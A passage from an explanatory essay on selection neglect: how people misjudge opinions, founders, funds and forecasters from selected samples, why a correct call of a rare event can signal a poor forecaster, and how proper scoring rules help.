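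Enke scores each answer by its degree of neglect. A score of 0 means the participant allowed fully for the missing numbers, and 1 means they simply averaged the visible ones. The average score in the main condition was 0.49. If an outsider showed the same degree of neglect and saw a sample of the hundred commentators with 38% dissenters, when the true share was 3%, they would estimate about 20%.

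As with the taxi problem, the average combines distinct groups. Enke classified 224 participants by the method that best fitted their answers. About 74 allowed for the missing numbers, and 51 averaged only the numbers they saw. By this count, the second group was 23% of participants, though Brundage and colleagues describe it as roughly half. Most of the others changed their approach from task to task. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Many outsiders might therefore answer 3% or 38%, with fewer near 20%.

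Trouble with arithmetic can't explain much of this. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. In another version of the experiment, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them, picked at random instead of by a biased rule, so the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Participants neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before. Enke concludes that the missing numbers often did not come to mind, and that people average whatever they see.

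### Founders who dropped out

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, used material closer to what people read in newspapers and business books. One group of participants saw five "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, each with a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. Spotify, for example, appeared with Martin Lorentzon in the first list and Daniel Ek in the second. A third group saw no examples.

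Participants then chose between two unnamed founders, one a graduate and one a dropout, and won a dollar if their pick had started a unicorn. The researchers told them that both founders came from a representative database and that there were plenty of successful founders of the other kind. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who correctly answered questions about this information.

Among people who saw examples of founders who had graduated, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. The researchers argue that the examples should have made no difference, because people could learn from them only that some successful founders were of the kind shown.

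A fair sample of successful founders would have been informative. If 10% of all founders had dropped out but 30% of successful founders had, dropouts would be more likely to succeed. But the researchers had chosen the five dropouts for being dropouts, and a list made that way looks the same whether 10% or 30% of successful founders dropped out. Similarly, the outsider can't judge how alarmist a magazine is from five alarming columns that a friend has collected from it.

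A yes-or-no bet may make the effect look larger than it is. Opinion was almost evenly divided without the examples, so a slight change of mind could flip a bet. To check this, Lifchits and colleagues asked people how confident they were. In every group, at least 74% said they were at least fairly confident, and many gave reasons, for example that dropouts are more creative or that graduating takes persistence. Those who saw dropouts mostly gave reasons that favoured dropouts. But 74% of people who had seen no evidence were also at least fairly confident, so the confidence may have come after the choice.

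A second objection is that people normally assume they are shown examples for a reason, so participants may have taken the researchers' choice of dropouts as a hint. Lifchits and colleagues reply that participants had confirmed that counterexamples existed, and that at most 3% of the explanations in any group mentioned doing what the researchers seemed to want. That answers most of the worry about participants trying to please the researchers. However, people can accept that counterexamples exist and still believe that the examples they saw are more typical.

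### The best two funds out of thirty

Companies that sell investment funds choose which ones to advertise. Koehler and Mercer's *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009) put the median performance rank of advertised funds between the 79th and 100th percentiles. Luck alone could produce such results. If a company runs 30 funds that differ only by chance, the best should on average beat about 97% of all funds, and the second best about 94%. A company with no skill could therefore advertise two apparent winners every year.

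Koehler and Mercer found that readers of such advertisements responded as if the companies had not chosen which funds to show. Both novices and financial professionals made this mistake, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. This suggests that knowing a field does not protect people from being misled by a selected sample, and that economists who read about other economists may be misled too.

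The small correction that worked, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, was to tell participants that they were seeing two of the 30 funds a company ran, rather than simply two funds. Readers can see from the number 30 how many chances the company had, just as they can learn the number of chances from the number of police officers in Alexander's essay. People who scored higher on a test of statistical reasoning made better use of this information.

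### Samples that people's own choices create

The bias can also come from decisions about what to try, with no editor or advertiser involved. Suppose 40% of business projects succeed, and an adviser can tell good ones from bad ones 75% of the time. If investors fund only what the adviser recommends, then out of 100 projects they fund 30 that succeed and 15 that fail. The recorded success rate is 67%. A newcomer who trusts this figure but has no adviser will invest far too readily, because nobody recorded what would have happened to the other 55 projects.

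In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave participants a problem of this general kind, in which their own choices produced useful but biased information. Participants saw everything they needed to correct for the bias, but almost none did so optimally. They did learn from the data, though mostly the wrong thing. Among those who settled on a fixed cut-off, the average was 1.90 without the selection problem and 2.29 with it, according to the paper's *Supplement* (2018). Brundage and colleagues report a similar result from an investment experiment by Kai Barron, Steffen Huck and Philippe Jehiel, in which participants generally treated the success rate of past projects as unbiased.

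Readers can create this kind of sample for themselves. If someone reads each new dissenter once and returns only to those who argue well, after a few years the dissenters they know best will all argue well. They may then forget how many they gave up on and expect the next one to be just as good.

### What reduces the error

Enke varied the experiment to see what would make people think of the missing numbers. The last row of the table comes from an earlier version of the experiment, described in a 2017 draft of *What You See Is All There Is*.

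| What Enke changed | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|
| Added a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown | The average score fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Made all the high numbers 130, instead of six different values | The score fell by 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Drew two numbers instead of six | The score fell by 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Gave participants six earlier tasks, with the true answer after each | No reduction |
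| Showed participants the estimates of two others who had the same information | Hardly anyone changed their answer |

The second and third rows matter most for explaining the error. In all these versions, every missing number was a 70 if the participant had guessed high, so filling the gap was equally easy. Only the sums involving the visible numbers became simpler, yet people neglected the missing numbers less. This suggests that handling the visible information distracts them from what is missing. A reader taking in dozens of headlines is probably at least as busy as a participant averaging six numbers.

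Feedback did not help participants in Enke's experiment. They learned the true average and what they would have earned, but not which numbers had been missing, so they could see that they had been wrong but not why. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jin and colleagues in which direct and repeated feedback did help participants playing a game against a sender who could withhold information. Newspaper readers rarely get either kind of feedback. If the economy crashes, they learn that the dissenter was right, but not how many forecasters had dissented.

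The hint was the most practical of these remedies, a single line of text that removed about two-fifths of the average error. But Enke's participants already knew what the missing numbers were like, so once they remembered them, they could count each one as 70. People in the founders experiment were also reminded of what had been left out, yet the examples still moved their bets by up to 55 percentage points. They had no figure to use for the missing cases, and newspaper readers seldom have one either.

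### Neglecting the bias, or not knowing its size

Readers may know that newspapers favour dissenters but not whether they favour them by a factor of 2 or 20. Brundage and colleagues call this *selection uncertainty* and argue that it is hard to tell apart from selection neglect outside the laboratory.

Suppose the hundred unemployment forecasts average 5%, but one newspaper prints the gloomier ones, so the forecasts its readers see average 6%. The newspaper's slant is one percentage point. A reader who does not allow for this selection concludes that forecasters expect 6% on average.

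A second reader knows that newspapers are selective. Before opening the paper, this reader expected the average forecast to be about 5%, with a standard deviation of one point. The reader also believes that newspapers' slants average zero, again with a standard deviation of one point. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = λ × (average seen) + (1 − λ) × (average expected beforehand)

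The weight λ (lambda) is σ²ₓ / (σ²ₓ + σ²_b), where σₓ is the reader's uncertainty about the forecasts and σ_b is their uncertainty about the slant. Here both are 1, so λ is a half and the estimate is 5.5%. That is too high, but it is the best estimate the reader could make from what they knew.

A third reader knows that the slant is exactly one point but corrects for only half of it. This reader also answers 5.5%, but in this case the answer is a mistake. A researcher who compared these three readers with readers of an unslanted newspaper would find that all three thought forecasters were gloomier. Complete neglect produces a larger difference than uncertainty, but Brundage and colleagues point out that most studies test only whether there is a difference. Even a study that measured its size could not distinguish the second reader from the third.

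The same ambiguity affects research on real beliefs. In Argentina, people's position in the local income distribution predicts where they think they stand nationally. They may be treating their neighbourhood as typical of the country, or they may know that it is unusual without knowing how unusual. After Norway made tax records easy to look up, poorer respondents rated themselves poorer than before, and richer respondents rated themselves richer. People who had been uncertain would change their answers this way, but people who had neglected selection probably would too.

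Studies of partisan television find that right-leaning channels move their viewers to the right, but they leave the same question open. Researchers who only observe who watches what must also account for people choosing channels that suit them. A pessimist, for example, may buy a gloomy newspaper because of opinions they already held.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two explanations because the experimenter can tell participants exactly how the selection works. Enke did this, and neglect persisted. The hint also helped participants, even though it told them nothing new about the rule and so should not have helped people who were merely uncertain. Uncertainty therefore can't explain most of the error in that experiment.

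It could explain more of the result with founders. Participants knew that the researchers had picked the examples, but not how many companies the researchers had looked through. Participants who assumed a short search might reasonably have taken five successful dropouts as weak evidence that dropouts do well, just as a dissenting article is still evidence about a magazine when the friend has looked through only five contributors. That would justify a small shift in belief, but hardly the confidence most participants reported.

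The two explanations also predict different patterns of error across many topics. People who know roughly how much newspapers overrepresent dissenters on average should overcorrect about as often as they undercorrect. People who neglect selection should nearly always err towards what they saw. The survey about toxic comments on Reddit fits neglect better, since nearly everyone guessed too high. But it covered only one topic, and people who underestimate how much a few accounts post would make the same error without neglecting selection.

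A survey of newspaper readers could test this more directly by asking what share of all commentators are dissenters, and how many times as likely the newspaper is to print a dissenter as an orthodox writer. Suppose 38% of the commentators a reader has seen were dissenters, and the reader thinks the newspaper favours dissenters five to one. The visibility formula then implies that dissenters make up about 11% of all commentators. A reader who answers 11% has used the sample properly, even if the true share is 3%, and needs only a better estimate of how strongly the newspaper favours dissenters. A reader who says "five to one" and still answers 38% knows about the bias but has not corrected for it.

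## Is the forecaster who called the rare event a good forecaster?

Suppose the crash comes, and editors ask the three commentators out of a hundred who predicted it what will happen next. The three deserve credit for one correct forecast. Whether to trust them more than their colleagues on the next question depends on how they reached that forecast and how many other alarms they have raised. Researchers have tested this on professional economic forecasters, so this section relies less on extrapolation than the earlier ones.

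### Two celebrated calls

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund to expect a housing bust, a jump in oil prices and a nasty recession. Listeners took him for a crank, but a year or two later he was advising heads of state and appearing on talk shows as "Dr. Doom" (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*, Boston Globe).

Keohane then lists some of Roubini's later forecasts. In October 2008 he predicted that hundreds of hedge funds would fail and that officials would soon be forced to shut the markets for one or two weeks, which didn't happen. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would fall below 600 that year, and it closed above 1,115.

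Three misses can't establish Keohane's suggestion that Roubini's foresight may be no better than the average person's. Keohane picked them for an article about failed prophets and doesn't say how many forecasts Roubini made in those years, so a reader who judges him by the misses ignores selection just as much as one who judges him by the hit. The direction of the errors is more informative. All three forecasts were too gloomy, as you would expect from a habitual pessimist, who would also have been gloomy in 2006. In Roubini's favour, he named the housing market, and a habitual pessimist would get that right less often than a general prediction of recession.

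Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of Hanmi Financial Group, visited a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while other economists expected both to weaken. He came first in the *Wall Street Journal*'s ranking of forecasters. In the two rankings before that, he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55. If the rankings were pure luck, a winner would have come 43rd or worse both times in only about 6% of cases. That hints that Sohn was a below-average forecaster, though again the researchers chose him to illustrate their argument.

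### The *Wall Street Journal* forecasts

The researchers, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, published their study in 2010 as *Predicting the Next Big Thing: Success as a Signal of Poor Judgment*. They used the *Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, and calculated how often each economist had correctly predicted such outcomes and how accurate each was overall.

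The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, missed by 41.5% on average across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013) in the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. If inflation were 3%, those errors would be about 1.2 and 0.5 percentage points.

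Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and Denrell says that in these, too, the people whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors. Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, says the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind being out of step. Laboratory participants have no television careers to protect, so publicity can't be the only reason that bold predictors do badly.

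### How a correct call can count against a forecaster

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* describes Denrell and Fang's model, in which a forecaster who takes all the evidence into account seldom predicts extreme outcomes because they are rare. A forecaster who overreacts to a single signal predicts them often, and so correctly predicts more of those that happen.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose unemployment varies from year to year in a bell curve around 5%, with a standard deviation of one point. Every forecaster gets a private clue, which is next year's true figure plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of one point. Because the clue's error varies as much as unemployment itself, the best forecast is halfway between the clue and 5%. Moving a figure towards the average in this way is called *shrinkage*. Cautious forecasters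 shrink their clues, while overreacting forecasters get equally good clues but report them unchanged. A few better-informed forecasters get clues with only half the error, and they correctly move them a fifth of the way towards 5%. A rare event here is a rate above 7%, which happens in 2.3% of years.

| | Cautious | Overreacting | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in all years, in points | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
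| Share of years above 7% that they call | 6% | 64% | 40% |
| Share of their calls above 7% that come true | 61% | 18% | 72% |
| Average error in years above 7%, in points | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

An overreacting forecaster is ten times as likely as a cautious one to have called the rare event. Even if cautious forecasters outnumber overreactors nine to one, whoever called it is slightly more likely than not to be an overreactor. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) applies the likelihood ratio to success, which is evidence of ability only to the extent that able people are more likely than others to achieve it. A correct bold forecast can be evidence of lower ability, because less able forecasters can be more likely to make one.

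Calling a rare event isn't always a sign of a poor forecaster, because better-informed forecasters also call such events more often than cautious ones do. Suppose 80 of a hundred forecasters are cautious, ten overreact and ten are better informed. About 15 will call a year above 7%, and their average error over all years is 0.61 points, compared with 0.56 for those who missed it. With 20 better-informed forecasters and 70 cautious ones, the two groups' average errors are almost the same. With still more better-informed forecasters, those who called the event would be the better ones. Whether a bold hit is a bad sign in a particular field therefore depends on how many people are bold because they know more and how many because they overreact, which only data can show.

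Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two are more likely a fluke. That is too strong as a general claim, but a second hit does help less than one might expect. In the example, the odds that someone is overreacting rather than well informed are 1.6 times their starting value after one hit and 2.5 times after two. False alarms separate the two types much better, because an overreactor is about 18 times as likely as a better-informed forecaster to raise one in any given year. An outsider who wants to know which type called the crash should therefore check what that forecaster predicted in years without one.

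### Objections to the survey evidence

A writer on the trading website Daily Speculations, who had worked on forecasting studies, criticized the study for covering only three years. The writer wondered why Denrell and Fang had not used more data or newer data, and whether they had cherry-picked the starting date. The writer had also never seen the 20% measure before, and thought the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between calling extremes and average error, would arise partly from how the measures were defined.

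The correlation between calling extreme events and having a poor overall record may come partly from how the calls are counted. A correct extreme call should by itself lower a forecaster's average error, so frequent callers would end up with poor records only by missing badly at other times, which is what Denrell and Fang set out to show. But as the website describes the measure, a call seems to count if it falls beyond the 20% line on the right side, however far beyond. Suppose the average prediction for inflation is 2% and the outcome is 2.5%. An economist who said 4% has called an extreme event and is wrong by 1.5 points, while one who said 2.3% has missed it and is wrong by 0.2. Calls like the 4% forecast would produce some of the correlation even without poor judgement in other years.

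A threshold of 20% is also low when the forecast is a small number. If economists expect an interest rate of 1%, an outcome of 1.2% counts as extreme. The United States had no recession during the survey period, so most of the "extreme events" must have been modest surprises in ordinary years. Applying the result to people who predict financial crises is still a stretch, though less of one than applying findings about faces to forecasters. And with about 50 economists, sampling error alone means the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

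In an exchange with Niederhoffer on the same site, Hauser pointed out that the kind of forecast and its time frame also matter. A survey that scores forecasts every six months would have scored a 2006 recession warning as wrong, although the recession began at the end of 2007.

### Why the best result may not come from the best person

Denrell and Fang's argument is about people who make bold predictions. In 2012, Denrell and Chengwei Liu made a later argument that covers any ranking by results, such as fund managers' returns or start-ups' profits. It applies when some results depend much more on luck than others do.

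Suppose ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a person's result is their ability plus luck. Luck has a variance of 1 for 90% of people and 25 for the other 10%, who are erratic. An observer sees only the result.

For a steady person, ability accounts for half the variance in results, so the best estimate of ability is half the result. For an erratic person, ability accounts for 1/26 of the variance, so the best estimate is the result divided by 26. The observer doesn't know which kind this person is, but the result is a clue, since steady people almost never score 6. The best estimate is therefore an average of the two estimates, weighted by how probable each kind is given the result.

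| Result | Probability that the person is erratic | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |

Expected ability rises with the result up to about 3.2 and then falls sharply. An observer hiring one person should choose someone who scored 3 over someone who scored 6. An erratic person would need a result of about 32 to match the person who scored 3. The person who scored 6 is still above average. Denrell and Liu's result is therefore milder than Denrell and Fang's, because the top performer, though not the best choice, need not be a bad one.

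The problem is worse in large groups. One erratic member in a group of ten comes top about a third of the time, but when ten members of a group of 100 are erratic, one of the ten comes top about 94% of the time, typically with a result near 8. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) traces this point to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which the winner among very many competitors is likely to be the one whose results vary most, whatever their average.

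In Denrell and Liu's own model, people differ in ability and in how strongly early success improves their later chances, so a lucky start can carry someone of middling ability to the very top. At a science festival, Liu described their simulation of a 50-round game with five million players, according to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*. He said the richest people are "still pretty good, but not necessarily the best".

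Liu and Tsay describe a real test from pop music, an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th on average. The acts with the best prospects for their next single had peaked between 22nd and 30th. Record companies that sign whoever has just had the biggest hit would therefore do better to sign acts a little further down the chart. Word of mouth magnifies luck in music, but it may do so much less in economic forecasting, where popularity doesn't make a forecast more likely to come true.

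The same result can also occur when everyone's luck comes from the same heavy-tailed distribution, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* (2017). In their simplest version, half of all firms have skill 1 and half have skill 0, and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, a firm with a performance of 2 is 82% likely to be skilled, and a firm with a performance of 6 is almost certain to be. If luck follows their heavy-tailed distribution, the probability is 71% at a performance of 2, 59% at 6, and barely above the initial 50% at 100, because a result that extreme is almost entirely luck for skilled and unskilled firms alike.

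In the same simulations, Denrell and colleagues removed the worst-performing tenth of firms in every period. When each firm's luck was heavy-tailed and lasted for its whole life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share kept rising. This suggests that passing many separate tests is good evidence of skill even when luck is heavy-tailed, which is a reason to prefer a long record of ordinary forecasts to a single spectacular forecast.

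Luck matters more in some fields than in others. Denrell contrasts the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody reaches the final without exceptional ability, with trading and start-ups, where largely unskilled people sometimes become rich. Luck probably matters less in forecasting tomorrow's weather than in forecasting next year's economy.

### What happens when only disasters count

People usually judge forecasters after something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the scientists, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2015. None of the courts asked how often the same scientists had been right not to raise an alarm.

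Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only by extreme events favours bad forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where one-third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. A forecaster who knows nothing always says 0. An "extremist" knows as much as the ideal forecaster but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast.

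| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows nothing | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is about four times the ideal forecaster's and three times that of the forecaster who knows nothing. But anyone who looks only at the highest 5% of outcomes will conclude that the extremist is the best of the three.

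The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. Only a third of that is predictable, so the ideal forecast for these cases averages 0.69, about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.19, about 1.1 too high. It is closer because it is exaggerated, and the extremist foresaw these outcomes no better than the ideal forecaster. The extremist exaggerates in every other case too, which greatly harms accuracy, but nobody counts those errors. Roubini's three misses fit this pattern, though three cases can't show that his forecasts were biased in the same way.

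Judging forecasters by extreme events favors the extremist only when prediction is hard. Lerch and colleagues found that the ideal forecaster wins even on extreme cases if the predictable part is large enough. For the average errors above, the extremist stops winning when about 40% of the variance is predictable. Storms are therefore a safer test of weather forecasters than crashes are of economists, because weather is easier to predict.

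Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal with real data, using four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time beat a simpler model with constant volatility in all eight comparisons (two variables, two time horizons and two scoring methods). When they scored only the 10% or so of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, the simpler model won all eight. On that restricted score, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense and shows that the restriction is misleading.

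### Scoring every forecast

Lerch and colleagues call considering all the available cases, including years without extreme outcomes, "arguably the only remedy". When a forecast is a single number, such as an unemployment rate, they see no obvious way to give extra weight to extreme outcomes without bringing the problem back.

An evaluator can still group forecasts, as long as the groups depend on what the forecaster said and not on what happened. Tichy (2023) explains the difference with a supermarket in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Suppose the manager checks the forecasts for items that sold nothing on a given day. Any wrong forecast will have been too high, because sales forecasts can't be below zero, and the manager will wrongly conclude that the system overestimates slow sellers. If the manager instead takes all the items with a forecast of two sales and finds that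 they sold two on average, the forecasts are sound. For crashes, an evaluator should check what happened in all the years when the commentator predicted one. In the invented unemployment example, 18% of the overreacting forecaster's calls came true, compared with 72% of the better-informed forecaster's, although the overreactor had called more of the actual events.

Forecasts that give probabilities can also be graded with a *proper scoring rule*, under which people get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a commentator believes a crash has a 3% chance and says 3%, the expected penalty is 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03², or about 0.03. If the commentator says 38% instead,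 it is about 0.15.

Suppose the public checks forecasts only after a crash. The penalty is then (1 − the stated probability)², so the best strategy is to say 100% every year. If the public also checks in quiet years but gives a crash year 20 times as much weight, the best answer for somebody who believes 3% is 38%. The outsider saw the same share of dissenters when editors made dissenters 20 times as visible, because the visibility formula applies in both cases. Lerch and colleagues show that weighting a proper score by the outcome rewards forecasters for multiplying the probabilities they believe by the weights and then rescaling them to add up to one.

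People who care mainly about crashes can use a *proper weighted scoring rule*. It scores every forecast, including those for years without a crash, but only on the probabilities the forecaster gave to extreme outcomes. A commentator who gives a 38% chance of a crash every year therefore receives a penalty in each year without one. In the simulation, this restored the correct ranking, with penalties of 0.018 for the ideal forecaster, 0.019 for the one who knew nothing and 0.575 for the extremist. With the growth and inflation data, the more flexible model again beat the simpler one in all eight comparisons.

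The weighted rule identifies the extremist but barely separates an informed forecaster from an uninformed one (0.018 against 0.019), because so little about the highest 5% of outcomes can be predicted. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary ones at picking out the better forecast. If no outcome falls in the extreme region, a weighted rule favours whoever gave that region the lowest probability. An ordinary proper score over all cases is usually good enough.

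### Rewards for being different

Some bold forecasters may know that they are exaggerating. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares two kinds of reward. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters spread their forecasts out more than their information justifies. When they want a reputation for being well informed, and their audience takes their forecasts at face value, they move them towards what everybody already expects.

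Prizes that go only to winners can lead people to make different predictions even when they hold the same beliefs. In a simplified contest, a hundred commentators all privately think a crash has a 5% chance, and those who turn out to be right share a prize. If 97 predict no crash and three predict one, each of the 97 expects 0.95/97 of the prize, or 0.98%, while each of the three expects 0.05/3, or 1.7%. It remains worthwhile for someone in the majority to switch until five people predict a crash. Those five hold the same beliefs as the other 95, so if the crash comes and makes them famous, their success won't be evidence of better judgement.

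Concern for reputation pushes forecasters in the opposite direction, so the two motives can offset each other. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines them in one model with a third, plain bias. Which motive is stronger presumably depends on the job. A bank economist whose clients see every forecast has a reputation to protect, while a television guest whose viewers remember only the correct calls is in something closer to a contest.

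Denrell says he and Fang chose the *Wall Street Journal* forecasts because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike sports pundits, whose outrageous predictions draw viewers. But the *Journal* ranked its forecasters, and Sohn made headlines by coming first, so the survey was a kind of contest. Some of the economists who looked like poor judges may have had sound judgment but made bold forecasts to try to win.

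LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 study of the same motive by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, who looked at forecasters who state probabilities. In their model, forecasters who want to beat each other state more extreme probabilities than they believe, and the more competitive they are, the more they exaggerate. They accept a worse score for a better chance of coming out ahead, and they look overconfident as a result. Proper scoring rules are meant to encourage honest forecasts, but they fail to do so when people care about their rank rather than their score.

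Lichtendahl and Winkler advise decision-makers to move stated probabilities back towards 50%. That suits a question with roughly even odds, such as whether share prices will rise this month, where someone who says 90% probably believes something like 75%. But if a commentator says a crash has a 30% chance when crashes happen in 3% of years, they have probably exaggerated upwards from a figure nearer 3%, and moving the forecast towards 50% would make it worse.

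### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from political experts over two decades for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Keohane, the experts did about as well as chance, and experts in greater demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

Editors could create the link between fame and error even if they ignored accuracy. If a group has nine cautious forecasters for every overreacting one, and boldness makes a forecaster 20 times as visible, overreactors are 10% of the forecasters but 69% of those the public sees. The average error is 0.59 points for the whole group and 0.73 for the visible forecasters. Fame may also damage judgement directly. Keohane cites research suggesting that an accurate prediction can make people overconfident, so that they make bolder bets and more mistakes. Telling these explanations apart requires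 knowing what forecasters were like before they became famous, which a correlation between fame and error at one time doesn't show.

Attention doesn't always go to the wrong person. When the interviewer asked whether to dismiss Nate Silver, the statistician who had just correctly predicted the 2012 presidential result in all 50 states, Denrell replied that Silver seemed a good predictor. Silver had received more coverage than others for saying much the same thing more precisely. Predicting 50 states was also a better test than predicting one crash.

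A later study, DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), looked at academic standing instead of media fame. It asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* reports that full professors did no better than associate professors, assistant professors or doctoral students, and that academics with many publications and citations did no better than those with few. Experts were more accurate than non-experts on one measure but not on another.

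Those results are less damning than Tetlock's. He found that experts in demand did worse, while the eminent academics did about the same as everybody else, or possibly slightly worse. This roughly fits the argument about boldness, since professors don't have to make startling forecasts to be cited.

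## When the standout deserves the attention

A reader with an hour a week for economics can't usefully divide it among a hundred commentators at 36 seconds each. Some commentators teach more than others, and spending half the hour on one of them may be the best use of it. A reader may also be right to give the three who expect a crash more weight than 3 in 100, because the other 97 may not have reached their views independently.

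### A few people can do much of the work

Among authors who reach the *New York Times* bestseller list, the top 1% stay on it more than 25 times as long as the median author, according to Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on individual achievement. In the heavy-tailed fields they looked at, the top 1% accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total.

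Suppose that 99 of the hundred commentators each publish one useful idea a year and the other publishes 40, or 29% of the total. A reader who follows one commentator at random can expect 1.39 useful ideas a year, while a reader who follows the best one gets 40. The best commentator therefore matters far more than the average when a reader is choosing whom to follow. But 40 is a poor estimate of what a typical commentator publishes, since the other 99 publish one each.

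The evidence that whole professions look like this comes largely from *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), which studied 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted articles in the top five journals in each of 54 fields over nine and a half years. The 25,006 authors in agriculture averaged 1.91 articles. If their output had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, about 35 of them would have had ten or more articles, but 460 did. Similarly, 173 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than 13 terms, while a bell curve would predict 13 people at most. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that performance follows a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution.

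Almost any lopsided curve would have fit better than the bell curve, though. The standard deviation in agriculture was 2.54 articles, so a bell curve would have given about 23% of the authors a negative number of articles. Daniel and Todd also warn that heavy-tailed distributions are hard to tell apart in real data. They give little weight to the few papers on whether performance in typical jobs follows a bell curve, because they doubt the statistics.

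Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, objected that the extreme results may have come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their key demonstration concerned samples from only the upper tail of a bell curve. The agriculture figures are such a sample, since they include only people with an article in a top journal. If you keep only people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 6% of them are more than three above it. A chart of this group slopes down from a crowd on the left to a few people on the right, although the full population follows a bell curve.

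This objection matters a lot to an employer who wants to know how workers differ. It matters less to a newspaper reader, who chooses only among people good enough to have a column and so faces a lopsided sample whatever its cause.

Success can exaggerate differences in quality, which is a bigger problem for the reader. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review doubted that the top author was 25 times as talented, and suggested that the author and their marketing team were only slightly better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another gave the example of the tenth-best economics textbook, which almost nobody buys but which may be nearly as good as the best. If columns work like textbooks, a reader loses very little by skipping the most famous columnist.

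The reader also has to find the best commentator before reading them. Daniel and Todd distinguish how unequal results turn out to be from how far anyone could have predicted those differences, and they found the second question much harder. Their strongest example of predictable differences is science, where past citations predict later citations and awards such as the Nobel Prize. One commenter added the example of a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with its highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with its lowest.

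Forecasting accuracy seems to be partly predictable too. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), which covers 100 research projects, people who forecast one study's results accurately tended to do well on others. Being an expert in the field didn't help, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. So a long track record is a reasonable guide to whom to read, but a confident manner or one spectacular hit is a bad one. This doesn't show that the commentator with 40 ideas is one of the three who expect a crash.

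### Where the ninety-seven got their opinions

People who doubt string theory seldom spend their careers on it. A survey of string theorists therefore reaches the people who know the theory best, but most of them found it promising enough to take up. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, makes this argument about experts in general. Its other main example is philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the PhilPapers survey of philosophers.

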